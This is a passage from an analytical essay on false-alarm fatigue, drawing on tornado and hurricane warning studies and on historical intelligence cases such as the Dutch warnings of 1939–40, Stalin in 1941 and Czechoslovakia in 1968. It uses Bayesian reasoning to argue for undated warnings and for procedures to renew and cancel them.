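An unnecessary hurricane evacuation disrupts people's lives far more than a few minutes in a basement, but one in South Carolina in 1996 can't have put many people off evacuating again. The governor ordered nearly identical coastal evacuations that year for hurricanes Bertha and Fran, and both storms came ashore in North Carolina. *Crying Wolf* (Dow 1998) reports interviews that Dow and Susan Cutter held with 271 residents at shop entrances less than two weeks after Fran. Evacuation rose from 42 per cent for Bertha to 60 per cent for Fran, the stronger storm, and 76 per cent made the same choice both times. If these figures all cover the same people, about 21 per cent stayed for Bertha and left for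 Fran, and only about 3 per cent left for Bertha and stayed for Fran. Fewer might have left for Fran if it had been weaker.

Dow concluded that "crying wolf" played only a minor role in the decisions, but she also saw a loss of officials' credibility. Between 6 and 8 per cent of residents called the governor's office the most reliable source, against 15 to 18 per cent for the Weather Channel. The study had no measurement from before Bertha, so it can't show that false alarms caused this loss. But it raises the possibility that people who lose trust in one source still protect themselves by relying on another.

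### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The actual false-alarm ratio is calculated from counts of warnings and tornadoes, while the perceived ratio is what residents believe it to be. Lim and colleagues' respondents estimated the ratio at 39 per cent on average, but the actual ratio in their counties was about 87 per cent, and the two were not correlated. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to rate the frequency of false alarms from 1 to 10, about 65 per cent answered 1 or 2, although the official ratio was over 50 per cent in most of the areas.

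This makes Trainor and colleagues' main result harder to explain. If residents did not know that their county had a high ratio, they could hardly have calculated that its warnings deserved less weight. They may have learned from experience without being able to put a number on it, or become habituated. Or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way that affects both sheltering and deaths. Lim and colleagues' finding that the number of warnings made no difference is only weak evidence against habituation, because the counties they studied had received an average of about 13 tornado warnings in five years, which is probably too few to habituate anyone.

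Perceived ratios are no easier to interpret, because people's responses to warnings may affect the ratio they perceive. People who take shelter every time have more reason to notice when no tornado comes. This could explain why Lim and colleagues linked a high perceived ratio to more protective action. It could also explain a finding from a survey on several kinds of emergency. *Reconsidering The "Conventional Wisdom"* found that people who had experienced false alarms saw those events as more dangerous and wanted warnings of them. Lim and colleagues found no effect of the actual ratio, but it varied little in their sample, and about 30 per cent of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. Their result therefore does not rule out a moderate effect.

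LeClerc and Joslyn avoided these problems by setting the false-alarm ratio themselves and keeping the weather the same for every group. But their participants were playing a game, so they did not risk death and could not check a warning by looking outside or phoning a neighbour.

The studies also differ in what they count as a false alarm. The weather service counts a tornado warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warned period, even if one touches down just outside it. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) argued that such statistics misrepresent the number of false alarms. When Trainor and colleagues asked residents what a false alarm was, 41 per cent described a reasonable warning of something that did not happen as predicted, and 35 per cent described a warning without good cause. A hurricane that turns north and wrecks the next state is an error in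 the statistics, but people who see the damage on the news may take it as confirmation that the danger was real. This may be one reason the hurricane study found so little fatigue.

Recent work has not settled the dispute. *Socio-meteorology* (2021), a model of flood warnings in which public trust depends on recent successes and failures, calls the effect's existence "still debatable". *AWARE* (2025), a paper on delivering emergency warnings without an internet connection, treats the effect as established but bases this on earlier research.

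The evidence supports a modest average effect of false alarms on the public's response to storm warnings, but the effect could be much larger in particular places. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes Carnation, a town in Washington State where the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time the siren sounded. After repeated false alarms, he found that "nobody's coming up". None of the studies isolates the effect of one more false alarm, so none yields a usable value for *K*. Simmons and Sutter compared places with different long-run false-alarm ratios. Dow and Cutter followed people through a single unnecessary evacuation but could not separate its effect from that of a stronger storm.

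### Stating probabilities and explaining failures

The best evidence for any remedy comes from the road-salting game. With the aid's threshold at 20 per cent, showing participants the chance of freezing cut their average cost from $1,050 to $991 a night. Following the advice every time would have cost $920, so showing the probability closed almost half the gap. Compliance rose from 1.11 to 1.20. Raising the threshold to 30 per cent saved only $16 a night, a difference that could have been due to chance.

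Discounting is a plausible explanation. If an adviser says "apply salt" and the night stays warm, the advice looks wrong. If the adviser instead gives a 25 per cent chance of freezing, the listener expects three such nights in four to stay warm, so one warm night is little reason to think less of the source. If participants had stopped paying attention, adding a probability to the display would probably have helped them less.

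Stating a low probability can make people less likely to take a worthwhile precaution. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, salting the roads was worthwhile once the probability of freezing reached about 17 per cent. Between 17 and 23 per cent, participants who saw the probability salted less often than those who saw only a temperature. This matters for warnings of war, where precautions can be worth taking at 2 per cent. LeClerc suggested comparing the odds with their normal level, as doctors do when they say that a habit multiplies the risk of a disease. Instead of giving a 7 per cent chance of attack, the border service could say that an attack was fifteen times likelier than usual. LeClerc also noted that such comparisons can make people too cautious. It seems safer to give both the probability and the comparison, together with the probability at which each precaution becomes worthwhile.

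There is less evidence on whether explanations help. LeClerc told some participants how the aid produced its advice and that following it would give better results in the long run, but this made no difference. Explaining why a particular alert failed may work better. LeClerc cites a 2001 study of driver warning systems by Cotté, Meyer and Coughlin, which found that people tolerated false alarms better when they could recognise the cause. The tornado surveys can't settle this, because they measured responses to false alarms that nobody had officially explained. Trainor and colleagues point out that the weather service has no procedure for telling the public that a warning was false, or why.

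*False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note for people who issue warnings, recommends telling the public why false alarms happened. This is sensible, since an honest explanation takes little effort and lets people judge whether the error is likely to recur. The explanation can also lower trust, and should if the reason was carelessness.

*VigiFlood* (2020) tested a training game about flood alerts in France. Before playing, about 18 per cent of players said they were less vigilant after an alert they considered false. The share who intended always to be vigilant rose from 59 per cent before the game to 68 per cent after it. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 34, which would make the increase three people. The increase was also in stated intentions, not observed behaviour.

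### From the public and storms to officials and enemies

By Bayes' rule, officials who do not know how good a source is should trust it less after several failures, just as residents of a coastal town should. Officials are better placed than the public to make this adjustment because they can ask what the evidence was, have it checked against other reports, and hear in private why an alert failed. This makes them more like the air traffic controllers than like residents who hear only a siren. Private explanations may therefore do more to keep a minister responsive to later warnings than the public studies suggest, although none of those studies tested this.

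The size of the effect for tornado warnings does not transfer to strategic warnings. If compliance with a tornado warning falls by ten percentage points, ten more people in every hundred don't take shelter, and the others are as safe as before. In a government, a few people decide for everyone, so the same fall would add ten percentage points to the risk that the whole country is unprepared. The responses also differ in scale, since sheltering from a tornado usually takes minutes, and even an evacuation costs each family far less than a mobilisation costs a state.

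Attacks are also much rarer than frost. The students in the road-salting game saw 18 freezes in 60 nights and learned the outcome each time, so they could regain trust in a source that deserved it. The border service issues about twelve false alarms for every correct warning. Even if it performs exactly as designed, a minister who looks at any three of its alerts has about a four in five chance of seeing only false alarms. A minister who doesn't know the expected ratio in advance may be surprised by this and dismiss a useful service before it issues a correct warning.

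*The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (2019), a game-theoretic model, offers two ways to keep people responding. One is to give the authority a clearer signal of danger and tell the public that it has one. The other is to make the authority lose more by issuing an order, so that people can infer that it takes the danger seriously. A minister might read an intelligence chief's warning in the same way if the chief stood to lose something by being wrong. But the model assumes that people know the authority's incentives, and a penalty high enough to make warnings credible could also discourage the chief from warning of unlikely threats that still justify precautions.

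Finally, a failed alert is weaker evidence against an intelligence source than against a weather service, because the response to the alert may have prevented the attack, whereas no response can prevent a storm. Suppose the response stops half of the attacks that would otherwise have come. A good source's alerts would then come true 25 per cent of the time instead of 50, and a poor source's 5 per cent instead of 10. After three failures, the chance that the source is good would be 33 per cent instead of 15. Unlike a storm, an enemy can also stage alarms to wear the defenders out.

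Even with floods, a quiet outcome can be a reason for more vigilance. *VigiFlood* points out that heavy rain which causes no flood may still saturate the soil and fill the rivers, making the next rain more dangerous. A postponed attack presents a similar danger.

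## Handling accurate warnings whose dates kept moving: 1940 and 1941

In November 1939 a German officer began giving the Netherlands the dates on which Hitler planned to invade. The dates were genuine, but Hitler kept postponing the attack until May 1940. A year later, Soviet agents sent Moscow forecasts of a German invasion of the Soviet Union, which Hitler also postponed. Decision-makers in both countries rejected the warnings before any date had lapsed, even in the Dutch case, which Grabo considered one of history's clearest examples of the cry-wolf effect. The lapsed dates did do some harm in the Netherlands.

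### Oster's reports, November 1939 to April 1940

The officer was Colonel Hans Oster, second in command of the Abwehr, German military intelligence. He hated the Nazis and had organised an abortive coup in 1938. His contact was a close friend, Major Gijsbertus Sas, the Dutch military attaché in Berlin. *Majoor Sas en kolonel Oster* (Tigchelaar, 2005) describes an early success for Sas. In late June 1939 he reported that Germany would probably attack Poland in early September, and on 27 August he gave the number of divisions waiting to attack. Germany invaded on 1 September.

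Sas then concluded from German deployments that the Netherlands would be next. Oster did not agree until 20 October. On 7 November Oster told Sas that the attack was set for the 12th. Sas took the night train to The Hague, where he swore to the prime minister, two other ministers and the commander-in-chief, General Reynders, that the attack would begin on the 12th. They replied that they did not believe a word of it, although a British source had given the same warning.

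On 9 November the government nevertheless cancelled all leave and ordered about 40,000 soldiers back to their posts, according to DBNL's *Alle verloven in Nederland ingetrokken*. The defence minister also had more than 5,000 hectares flooded in front of the Grebbe Line, a main defensive position, forcing about 2,000 people out of their homes.

No attack came on the 12th. Whaley (1969), in *Stratagem*, the study from which Grabo took her figures on delayed attacks, lists 18 successive dates for the offensive and the alerts that each one caused:

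| Date set for the attack | When Hitler set it | Countries that went on alert |
|---|---|---|
| Three early dates, the first only "as soon as possible" | 27 September to 17 October 1939 | None listed |
| 12 November | 25 October | Netherlands, Belgium, France |
| 15 November | 7 November | France |
| Eight dates from 19 November to 1 January | 9 November to 12 December | None listed |
| 9–14 January 1940 | 27 December | Belgium, France, Britain |
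| 17 January, 20 January, then "spring" | 10 to 20 January | None listed |
| 10 May | Probably 16 March | Belgium, France, Britain |

On this chronology, Hitler postponed the attack from 12 to 15 November on the same day that Oster gave Sas the earlier date, so it was already out of date when Sas swore to it. The Dutch measures cannot have caused this first postponement, since they came two days after it.

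Grabo gives 29 postponements, while Whaley's list implies 17. Some of the difference may be the day-to-day delays that Luftwaffe weather forecasters caused in early May, which Whaley mentions but does not list separately. On either count, the Dutch heard many dates that passed without an attack, but Whaley records only one that put their forces on alert.

By 13 November, when Sas went back to Berlin, he had no credibility left in The Hague. Reynders had telephoned the palace to stop him from seeing the queen. In December Sas sent another date and details of the plan, including the use of parachutists and German soldiers in Dutch uniforms. Reynders decided to recall him.

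On 10 January a German aircraft made a forced landing in Belgium with two majors on board, one carrying orders for the invasion. He tried to burn them, but enough survived to show the outline of the plan. Belgium went on alert and informed Britain and France. Reynders thought the Germans had planted the papers, and did not change his mind when Sas confirmed from Berlin that they were real. Hitler then put the attack off until spring, partly because of the weather and partly because he did not know how much the Belgians had learned, so the leak itself helped to make the date wrong. In February he also adopted a different plan, with the main attack through the Ardennes forest.

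On 3 April Sas reported that Germany was about to invade Denmark and Norway. His telegram went missing in The Hague, and nobody officially passed the warning to London. Sas warned the Danish and Norwegian attachés himself, and Germany invaded both countries on 9 April. A correct forecast should restore some trust in a source, but the foreign minister never saw the telegram and so could not give Sas credit for it.

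### The last warnings and what each country did

RealClearHistory's *End of Phoney War and Fall of France* (2017) says that Oster gave Sas the exact date of the invasion on 3 May. Given the daily postponements that Whaley describes, it is doubtful that anyone knew the date so early. The Dutch shared this warning with Belgium, but neither country told Britain or France. Around midday on 9 May, Oster told Sas that the attack was set for the next morning. That evening Oster checked for a postponement and found that no counter-orders had gone out. Sas telephoned The Hague on an open line and said that the attack would come at daybreak. An officer there rang back to check, and German eavesdroppers intercepted that call.

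The Dutch recalled troops and flooded land in November. According to the online encyclopedia article *German invasion of the Netherlands* on Safekipedia, their military also began preparing fully for war after the invasion of Denmark and Norway. Grabo's claim that the Dutch ignored the warnings and failed even to alert their forces before the attack is therefore wrong as a description of the whole period.

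Her statement is closer to the truth for the final night. Tigchelaar agrees that the authorities disregarded Sas's last reports. Whaley adds that they had not alerted the frontier guards, despite the warning about disguised soldiers. At about 4 a.m. a German unit used disguises to seize the bridges at Gennep. The same trick failed at Maastricht because the Dutch set off their demolition charges during the fighting. So the Dutch had prepared, but they seem to have wasted most of the extra hours Sas's call gave them.

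The Belgians put their forces on general alert. Accounts of the French response conflict. Grabo writes that the French seem to have ignored their own intelligence service, which advised them on 9 May that the attack would come the next day, whereas Whaley lists a French alert for that date. The difference probably mattered little, because a day's notice would not have corrected the French command's mistake about where the main blow would fall. The command expected Germany to attack through the Low Countries, with the main blow in the north, and had left 95 miles of front in the Ardennes to 12 mediocre divisions. Germany sent 44 divisions through that sector.

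An alert could not have saved the Netherlands, which capitulated on 14 May 1940, or Belgium, which surrendered on 28 May. In 1935, the head of the Dutch staff college had already concluded that his country could not be defended against Germany. In terms of the cost-loss rule, a warning could have avoided only a small share of the loss, although that share might have included a few important bridges.

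### How much fatigue explains in 1940

Fatigue would explain why the Dutch government responded differently to the two warnings. In November it recalled 40,000 men on a warning that its ministers said they did not believe. In May it did little about a warning from the same source, even though the warning was confirmed after the usual time for a postponement had passed. The responses also differed partly because by May the army had already spent a month preparing for war and had fewer steps left to take.

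Fatigue cannot explain the initial disbelief, because the ministers expressed it on 8 November, four days before the first date lapsed. The quiet day on 12 November confirmed an opinion that officials already held for other reasons. In September Oster had invited Sas to join a coup against Hitler, and Sas had reported this to The Hague. The general staff began to suspect that the Germans were using him to spread false information. A retired general who went to Germany to check his reports dismissed them as panic. Reynders was also angry that Sas had taken his warnings to ministers. The foreign minister wanted neutrality so strict that the government prohibited joint defence planning with Britain, France and Belgium in case it gave Hitler a pretext.

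The first dated warning therefore led to action, even though it was not believed. A single warning in May, with none before it, might well have led the Dutch to alert the frontier, but a similar case in Yugoslavia makes that uncertain. On 27 March 1941 a coup broke Yugoslavia's pact with Germany, and Hitler invaded ten days later. Oster warned the Yugoslav attaché in Berlin. There had been no time for a series of predicted dates to pass without an attack, yet Whaley finds that the Yugoslav general staff disbelieved its ample and accurate warnings and responded only by declaring Belgrade an open city.

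Whaley's statistics also allow for other causes of surprise. False alerts preceded 17 of the 102 surprise attacks he examined and 3 of 61 attacks that did not achieve surprise. This fits a cry-wolf effect, but no false alert preceded the other 85 surprise attacks. Whaley says that some of the earlier warnings had been authentic in five cases. Four of these are the Soviet Union in 1941 and the Netherlands, Belgium and France in May 1940, which he counted as three separate cases.

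### The warnings to Moscow in 1941

Hitler ordered preparations for Operation Barbarossa, the invasion of the Soviet Union, to be complete by 15 May 1941. After the coup in Yugoslavia he postponed the operation by several weeks, and at the end of April he set it for 22 June. Any agent who had correctly reported a planned May attack would have looked wrong by June.

The best-known source is Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy in Tokyo with access to the German embassy. This account of his reports comes from Global Village Space, a news magazine and not a strong authority. On 5 March he sent microfilm of a German telegram that put the attack in mid-June. On 15 May he reported that it would start between 20 and 22 June. On 19 May he reported that Germany would use nine armies and 150 divisions, a figure he later raised. He also reported that there would be no ultimatum or declaration of war.

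Whaley lists Sorge and Oster among the sources who received "undeserved black marks" because an attack was postponed. If the magazine's dates are right, this is unlikely to be the main reason Moscow distrusted Sorge. His first forecast was about a week early, and he replaced it with a correct one a month before the first date passed. Stalin ridiculed him shortly before the invasion, but for his life in Japan, not for a failed forecast. Other agents' missed dates may still have damaged Sorge's credibility if Moscow treated everyone who predicted war as part of the same false alarm. This is a guess, because there is little evidence of how Moscow rated each source after each date passed.

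In 1940 and 1941, Moscow received 87 separate, credible warnings of a German invasion, according to one count cited in the CIA's *Review What Stalin Knew*. The last came on 21 June, when the German soldier Alfred Liskov crossed the border and said that the invasion was hours away. Moscow sent its border troops an alert at midnight, too late to help them.

### Why Stalin did not believe them

Nikita Khrushchev and others blamed Stalin for ignoring the warnings, while some writers blamed Soviet intelligence. According to *Book Reviews : Codeword Barbarossa*, Whaley's *Codeword BARBAROSSA* proposed instead that Hitler achieved surprise through a campaign of deception. In *Stratagem*, Whaley had already argued that German security was so poor that every detail of the operation leaked except Hitler's intentions, which only the deception still hid.

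The Germans could not hide millions of men in the east, so they gave false reasons for the build-up. One cover story was that Germany still meant to invade Britain. Ziemke's *Stalin Deceived* describes two operations, Shark and Harpoon, in which the German high command simulated preparations for landings from France and Norway. Another cover story was that the build-up was blackmail. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military-history website, German disinformation led Stalin to expect an ultimatum from Hitler demanding concessions, which Stalin could then decide whether to grant.

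The ultimatum story was especially damaging because it fitted the same evidence as the warnings. A report of more divisions on the border was as consistent with blackmail as with war. When an agent's predicted attack date passed quietly, that fitted blackmail too, since a blackmailer keeps his troops in place without using them. The missed dates may have done most of their harm by supporting this rival theory rather than by causing warning fatigue. The story also encouraged Stalin to wait, because it led him to expect one more warning, from Hitler himself.

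In her study of Pearl Harbor, Roberta Wohlstetter developed the popular theory that surprise happens because the true signals of an attack get lost among irrelevant ones, which she called noise. Whaley objected that an analyst who thinks this way is easy to manipulate, because he will mistake a planned deception for ambiguity in his data. This objection is strong in the Soviet case, where much of the noise was deliberate deception.

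But deception cannot be the whole explanation. By Whaley's own theory, a false story has to be plausible to the victim, so its success depends on what the victim already believes. Stalin had his own reasons for disbelief. Weapons and Warfare, drawing on the historian David Glantz, notes that the Soviet side took British warnings as an attempt to start a war between Germany and the Soviet Union. Stalin also knew that his reports contained disinformation, and he applied that label to whatever he preferred not to believe. His officials had seen what happened to people who contradicted him. German deception gave Stalin a specific false belief, and his own suspicions and hopes made him hold on to it. The evidence does not show which mattered more.

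Warning fatigue is a much weaker explanation for Stalin's disbelief than the other two. The Soviet Union had not gone through a series of expensive alerts, and Stalin's reasons for distrust did not depend on a predicted date having passed without an attack. He would probably have answered a first, single warning the same way, by saying that the British had invented it or that Hitler would state his terms first. Liskov's report did produce an alert, which suggests that Stalin's disbelief was not absolute, but the alert gave the border troops only a few hours to prepare.

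### Telling a postponed attack from an invented one

Dutch officials tried to find out whether Sas's source was real, but their methods could not have settled the question. The head of the foreign section of Dutch military intelligence went to Berlin and spoke to Admiral Canaris, Oster's superior. A civil servant tried to see Hermann Göring, did not get an appointment, and came home with reassurances he had heard on the train. Sas could not name Oster. When he told Reynders's successor, General Winkelman, that his informant was a senior German officer who opposed Hitler, Winkelman called the man contemptible.

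Officials first needed to know how often Hitler postponed his real attack dates. Suppose an official starts with even odds that a source is genuine, and that invented dates always pass without an attack. If he assumes that half of all genuine dates hold, three missed dates reduce the chance that the source is genuine to 11 per cent. If he knows that Hitler keeps only one date in ten, they reduce it to just 42 per cent.

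The next thing to check was the source's record on other events. Suppose that a genuine source had a 50 per cent chance of correctly forecasting the invasion of Norway, and a false one only 5 per cent. The Norway report would then raise the probability that the source was genuine from 42 per cent to 88, or from 11 per cent to 56 on the lower estimate. All these figures are invented, and a false source under German control might pass on some truths to win trust. But revealing the Norway invasion would have been very risky for Germany, because the invasion force travelled on warships that had to elude the British navy.

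Oster also reported the postponements, which the Dutch could check. A source who invented warnings could invent postponements too, but he couldn't control the weather. The reports deserved more weight if the delays matched periods when aircraft could not fly and German divisions stayed near the border throughout. Stalin could not have used troop positions to distinguish a planned invasion from blackmail, because the troops would have stayed near the border in either case. He needed evidence about whether Hitler intended to make any demands. Sorge's report that there would be no ultimatum was therefore the most useful kind of information Stalin could have had, if he trusted Sorge.

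Even a fully trusted source's report can go out of date. According to Whaley, Stalin learned from the German invasion on 22 June that a Soviet network in Switzerland had been sending him authentic German plans. On 10 August the network reported that Germany would attack towards Moscow, and this time he believed it. The report was accurate when it was sent, but on 21 August Hitler diverted the offensive south towards Kiev. Soviet intelligence detected the new deployment but dismissed it as a probe in support of the attack Stalin expected.

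## Keeping a warning in force without naming a date

Hitler's postponements made Oster's accurate dates look like false alarms. Grabo's remedy was to omit the date and forecast only that an attack was probable. Under this rule, an intelligence service should not relax its warning just because an enemy that seems ready has not attacked.

### Which judgments are most reliable

Grabo ranked four judgments, from most to least reliable:

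1. whether the enemy is preparing to attack
2. whether it has completed the necessary preparations
3. when it will complete them, if it has not
4. when it will strike

Armies can seldom hide large deployments, so analysts have a good chance of seeing that an enemy is preparing to attack. It is harder to judge when the preparations are complete. Grabo could not recall a case in which analysts could clearly tell that an attacker had finished stockpiling, because heavy supply traffic usually continues after the attack begins. Analysts who see the divisions arrive tend to conclude too early that the attacker is ready. The date of the attack is the least certain of all, because a commander whose troops are in position can change it at a few hours' notice, and a government that hopes to win by threats may wait for weeks.

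The ranking comes from Grabo's long experience as a warning analyst, not from a count of how often each kind of judgment was right. All her examples of the timing problem also ended in an attack. Crises that ended without one, such as those over Berlin and the Taiwan Strait, would be a harder test because an undated warning could have stayed in force for years.

### How often attack dates slip

Grabo's statistical evidence that dates are unreliable came from the 162 operations in Whaley's study. About 51 per cent started on schedule, 44 per cent late and 5 per cent early. These figures may overstate how many started on time, because Whaley counted an operation as on schedule when he had no data or was uncertain. Of the 64 dated operations that involved strategic surprise or deception, only 26, or 41 per cent, kept their original date.

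Suppose a source reports the dates of four unrelated attacks, and each date is correct when he reports it. With a 0.51 chance that each attacker keeps to his date, the chance that all four do is 0.51⁴, or about 7 per cent. At least one date will therefore turn out wrong about 93 per cent of the time, so a minister who drops any source after one wrong date will probably drop this one, even though all his reports were accurate.

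In Whaley's list of 162 operations, a new date was about as likely to slip as the one it replaced. Seventy-one operations (44 per cent) started late. Of those 71, 32 (45 per cent) slipped at least twice, and of those 32, 14 (44 per cent) slipped at least three times. The comparison is rough, because successive dates for the same attack are not independent. The figures also cannot show how often a postponed attack never came, because nearly all the operations on the list eventually went ahead.

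A lapsed date is still some evidence that no attack is coming. Suppose a service believes there is a 70 per cent chance that an enemy plans to attack on a reported date. If the plan is real, there is a 44 per cent chance that the attack will be late. Once the date has passed quietly, the chance that an attack is still coming is

(0.7 × 0.44) / (0.7 × 0.44 + 0.3), or about 51 per cent.

That is a substantial fall, but 51 per cent is still far above the thresholds of 2 and 11 per cent in the earlier border example. News that the enemy was bringing up more troops could raise the figure again.

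### Korea, June 1950

For at least a year before North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, American intelligence received about one report a month that the North would attack on a particular date. It took the report for June no more seriously than the others. Grabo thought this was justified because the sources were doubtful, and suspected that North Korean or Soviet intelligence had planted most or all of the reports. If so, the enemy had found a very easy way to make the Americans ignore reports of an attack.

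Official American intelligence publications had never forecast an attack, and because officials did not expect one, they put little effort into collecting information on North Korea. When observers detected some of the final preparations, they mistook them for exercises. After a year of reports predicting an attack on dates that then passed, the Americans still had no good answer to the question they could most easily have answered, whether North Korea was preparing to attack. They could reasonably have ignored every date and still used the reports as a reason to look more closely at troops and supplies, which are harder to fake than an agent's message.

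### Czechoslovakia, August 1968

In Czechoslovakia, unlike Korea, American intelligence saw the preparations clearly. Alexander Dubček, who became the Communist leader in January 1968, had begun reforms that alarmed Moscow. According to the CIA's history of the crisis, *Strategic Warning and The Role of Intelligence*, the Soviet Union began a large supply exercise on 23 July. It recalled reservists, took vehicles from the civilian economy and mobilised forces from Latvia to Ukraine. In early August a CIA office reported that the Soviet high command had prepared enough to intervene if the political leaders decided to.

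Soviet and Czechoslovak leaders had just held talks that seemed to end the crisis. American assessments soon placed less emphasis on the Soviet ability to invade, although that ability was growing. The supply exercise ran until 10 August, and more troops moved into Poland from the western Soviet Union during the first half of the month. Soviet forces invaded on the night of 20 August.

The apparent agreement was a good reason to think an invasion less likely, but the troops were still in place if it failed. Analysts also seem to have expected an attack as soon as the Soviet forces looked ready, and to have relaxed when none came. But the forces may not have been ready. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) points out that, on the military evidence alone, 20 August could have been the planned date all along. In that case the analysts were right that the Soviet Union was preparing but wrong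 about when it would finish, as one would expect from Grabo's ranking.

According to the CIA history, Moscow decided to invade only on 18 August, which complicates Grabo's criticism that American intelligence put off judging whether the Soviets would invade. If so, analysts in early August could not have discovered a decision to invade. They could still have warned that the Soviet Union was prepared to invade and might well do so if Dubček's concessions proved inadequate. CIA estimators had given a similar warning on 17 July, saying that for some time Moscow might intervene rather than let Czechoslovakia move towards abandoning communism or its Soviet alliance. Analysts could have repeated that judgment in August, alongside the news of fresh troops, without any new source.

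Waiting for better evidence did not help. An American satellite photographed Soviet vehicles painted with white crosses to distinguish them from identical Czechoslovak ones, but nobody recovered the film until after the invasion. On 20 August the CIA linked an emergency meeting of Soviet leaders to a likely invasion. Radio Prague's *CIA clearly warned of Warsaw Pact invasion in 1968* reports that President Lyndon Johnson rejected this interpretation, and the troops crossed the border that night.

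A better warning would probably not have saved Dubček in 1968. Grabo, in *Warning Intelligence*, cites Czechoslovakia as an example of a small country that an overwhelming force would have defeated however much warning it had. The case is better evidence of how analysts lose confidence in a warning than of what a sustained warning can achieve.

### Laos, 1969–70

In northern Laos, government forces usually gained ground in the rainy season, and North Vietnamese troops took it back in the dry season, from November to May. In autumn 1969 the North Vietnamese began moving towards the Plain of Jars unusually early, with parts of a division that they had not used there before. From the first week of October, the weekly American warning report forecast a major offensive without qualification. Later issues added that the offensive would come once the North Vietnamese had solved their supply problems.

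After eight weeks the analysts dropped the forecast. They still thought it was right, but their readers had begun to question it, and the warning was losing its effect. In mid-January they saw signs of more intense preparation and renewed the forecast. The offensive came in mid-February. Grabo says the delay did not surprise people who knew the area, because the North Vietnamese rehearsed each operation in detail and were nearly always slow to attack.

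Eight quiet weeks need not have changed the forecast much, as a hypothetical example shows. If there was a 70 per cent chance of an offensive in early October, and it was equally likely to start in any of the next 20 weeks if it came at all, then after eight weeks without an attack the chance that it was still coming would have fallen to 58 per cent. But the chance of an attack in the next week would have risen from 3.5 to 4.9 per cent, because fewer weeks remained in which it could come. On these assumptions, the analysts dropped the warning when the immediate danger was greater than when they had first issued it. This result depends on the enemy having a limited season in which to attack. If an attack can come at any time of year, quiet weeks may lower both probabilities.

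The gap of about six weeks did no obvious harm in 1969, but such a gap could have in 1971. That October the same division began a similar build-up. Analysts again forecast a major attack, and this time they mostly avoided calling it imminent. The attack came in mid-December with almost no tactical warning. If analysts had started warning in early October and stopped after eight weeks, as in 1969, the warning would have lapsed about two weeks before the attack. Despite the forecast, the government forces lost the whole plain within days.

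### Renewing and cancelling a warning

Grabo advised analysts to avoid precise dates, to give a range if leaders pressed for a date, and to use historical examples occasionally to explain why dates are so unreliable. An intelligence service also needs a procedure for renewing and ending warnings, because otherwise readers will lose interest and stop heeding them.

The original warning should state what would cancel it. The best conditions are changes that make an attack harder to launch, such as divisions going back to their home bases or civilian trucks returning to their owners. A reassuring speech is too easy to fake to be a good condition. Israel sent several thousand soldiers on leave the weekend before it attacked Egypt on 5 June 1967, and its new defence minister had said that it would rely on diplomacy for the present. Partial withdrawals can also mislead. Most of the Soviet troops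 exercising in Czechoslovakia had left by the end of July 1968, but they stayed just across the border, and Western observers noticed that their route signs were still up.

Each renewal of the warning should describe what has changed in the enemy's preparations. Readers who have grown used to seeing the same conclusion every week may still pay attention when another regiment arrives. If nothing has changed, the service should say so, and add whether the enemy is still paying to keep its forces in the field. A lull alone does not justify cancelling the warning, because the most visible preparations may already be complete.

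When an expected attack date passes, the service should explain where the date came from. An agent may have reported it, analysts may have worked it out from the build-up, or readers may have assumed that an enemy who was ready would attack at once. The missed date bears on the agent's reliability only if the agent reported it. The service should then give its best explanation for the delay and a revised probability. Readers will be more likely to believe the service if it told them beforehand that about half of all attack dates slip.

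The service should also schedule reviews of the warning, both at regular intervals and after events that might change the enemy's plans, such as the end of an exercise or the start of the rains. Grabo observes in *Warning Intelligence* that analysts are extremely reluctant to abandon a view they have put in print. Someone other than the original author should therefore make a fresh estimate at each review, and the service should then renew, weaken or cancel the warning.

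In the invented crisis between Marland and Toria, suppose that an agent had also reported 20 March as the date of the attack. Marland's intelligence service might have handled the warning like this:

| Date | What the service learns | What it tells the cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Three divisions are at the border with fuel, ammunition and field hospitals | Toria is probably preparing to attack, most likely by the end of May. The warning ends if the divisions and hospitals leave. Next review: 1 April |
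| 21 March | The agent's date has passed, floods have closed the roads and the divisions are still there | The warning stands at a lower probability. Floods may explain the delay |
| 1 April | More fuel has arrived | The warning stands at a higher probability. Next review: 1 May |
| Mid-April | The divisions and hospitals have left, and Toria says that its exercise is over | The warning ends because of the withdrawal, not the announcement |

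This procedure would cancel the warning in April even if Toria had only postponed the attack until September. Cancelling is reasonable because troops in barracks would have to move again before they could attack. But the service should tell the cabinet how quickly the divisions could return and which signs of a return it would expect to see first, and it should not say that Toria has given up on attacking.

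### Whether an undated warning can be wrong or useful

The warning in the table has no date, but it can still be proved wrong. Later reports or captured documents could refute its claim that Toria is preparing now. It also gives a range, so if June arrives without an attack, the warning counts as at least an apparent false alarm. The range also means the warning can be included when scoring a record of forecasts. A service could escape this test by extending the range at every review, so it should keep the original wording on file and count each extension as a new forecast.

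A commander can prepare a defence without knowing the date of an attack. The commander mainly needs to know how soon the enemy *could* attack, and analysts can estimate that more reliably than when it will. In 1945, the Japanese judged that Soviet forces would be ready at any time after 1 August. This gave commanders in Manchuria a deadline for their own preparations, though not the night of the attack. Analysts tend to think an attacker is ready sooner than it is, so when such estimates are wrong, the defender will usually be ready too early rather than too late.

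Predicting a late date for an attack is riskier than predicting an early one. In early 1972 analysts expected a North Vietnamese offensive against South Vietnam some time after mid-February, and it began on 30 March. Grabo defends the early forecast, arguing that, given the evidence available in February, suggesting that the attack was still six weeks away could have been dangerous.

Many useful measures also work whatever the date. Before 1 June 1967, American intelligence had reported that Israel was ready to launch a successful attack with little or no warning, but did not know the day. Israel then destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground, and Grabo blames Egypt's commanders for failing to disperse or protect at least some of the aircraft. The Soviet Union reacted by building individual shelters for its own planes, a one-time expense that protects them whenever an attack comes.

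The objection is much stronger for measures that cost money every week. In the invented example, there is a 70 per cent chance of an attack, spread evenly over 20 weeks, and preparation would halve a possible loss of 100. A permanent measure would be worth up to 35 (0.7 × 50), while one that protects the country for only one week would be worth up to 1.75 in the first week (0.035 × 50). An undated warning might therefore justify shelters, minefields and extra ammunition near the front, but not 20 weeks of full mobilisation. To justify full mobilisation, the commander would still need some sign that the attack was close, which may appear too late or not at all.

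## Deciding whether to alert again after a costly alert that proved unnecessary

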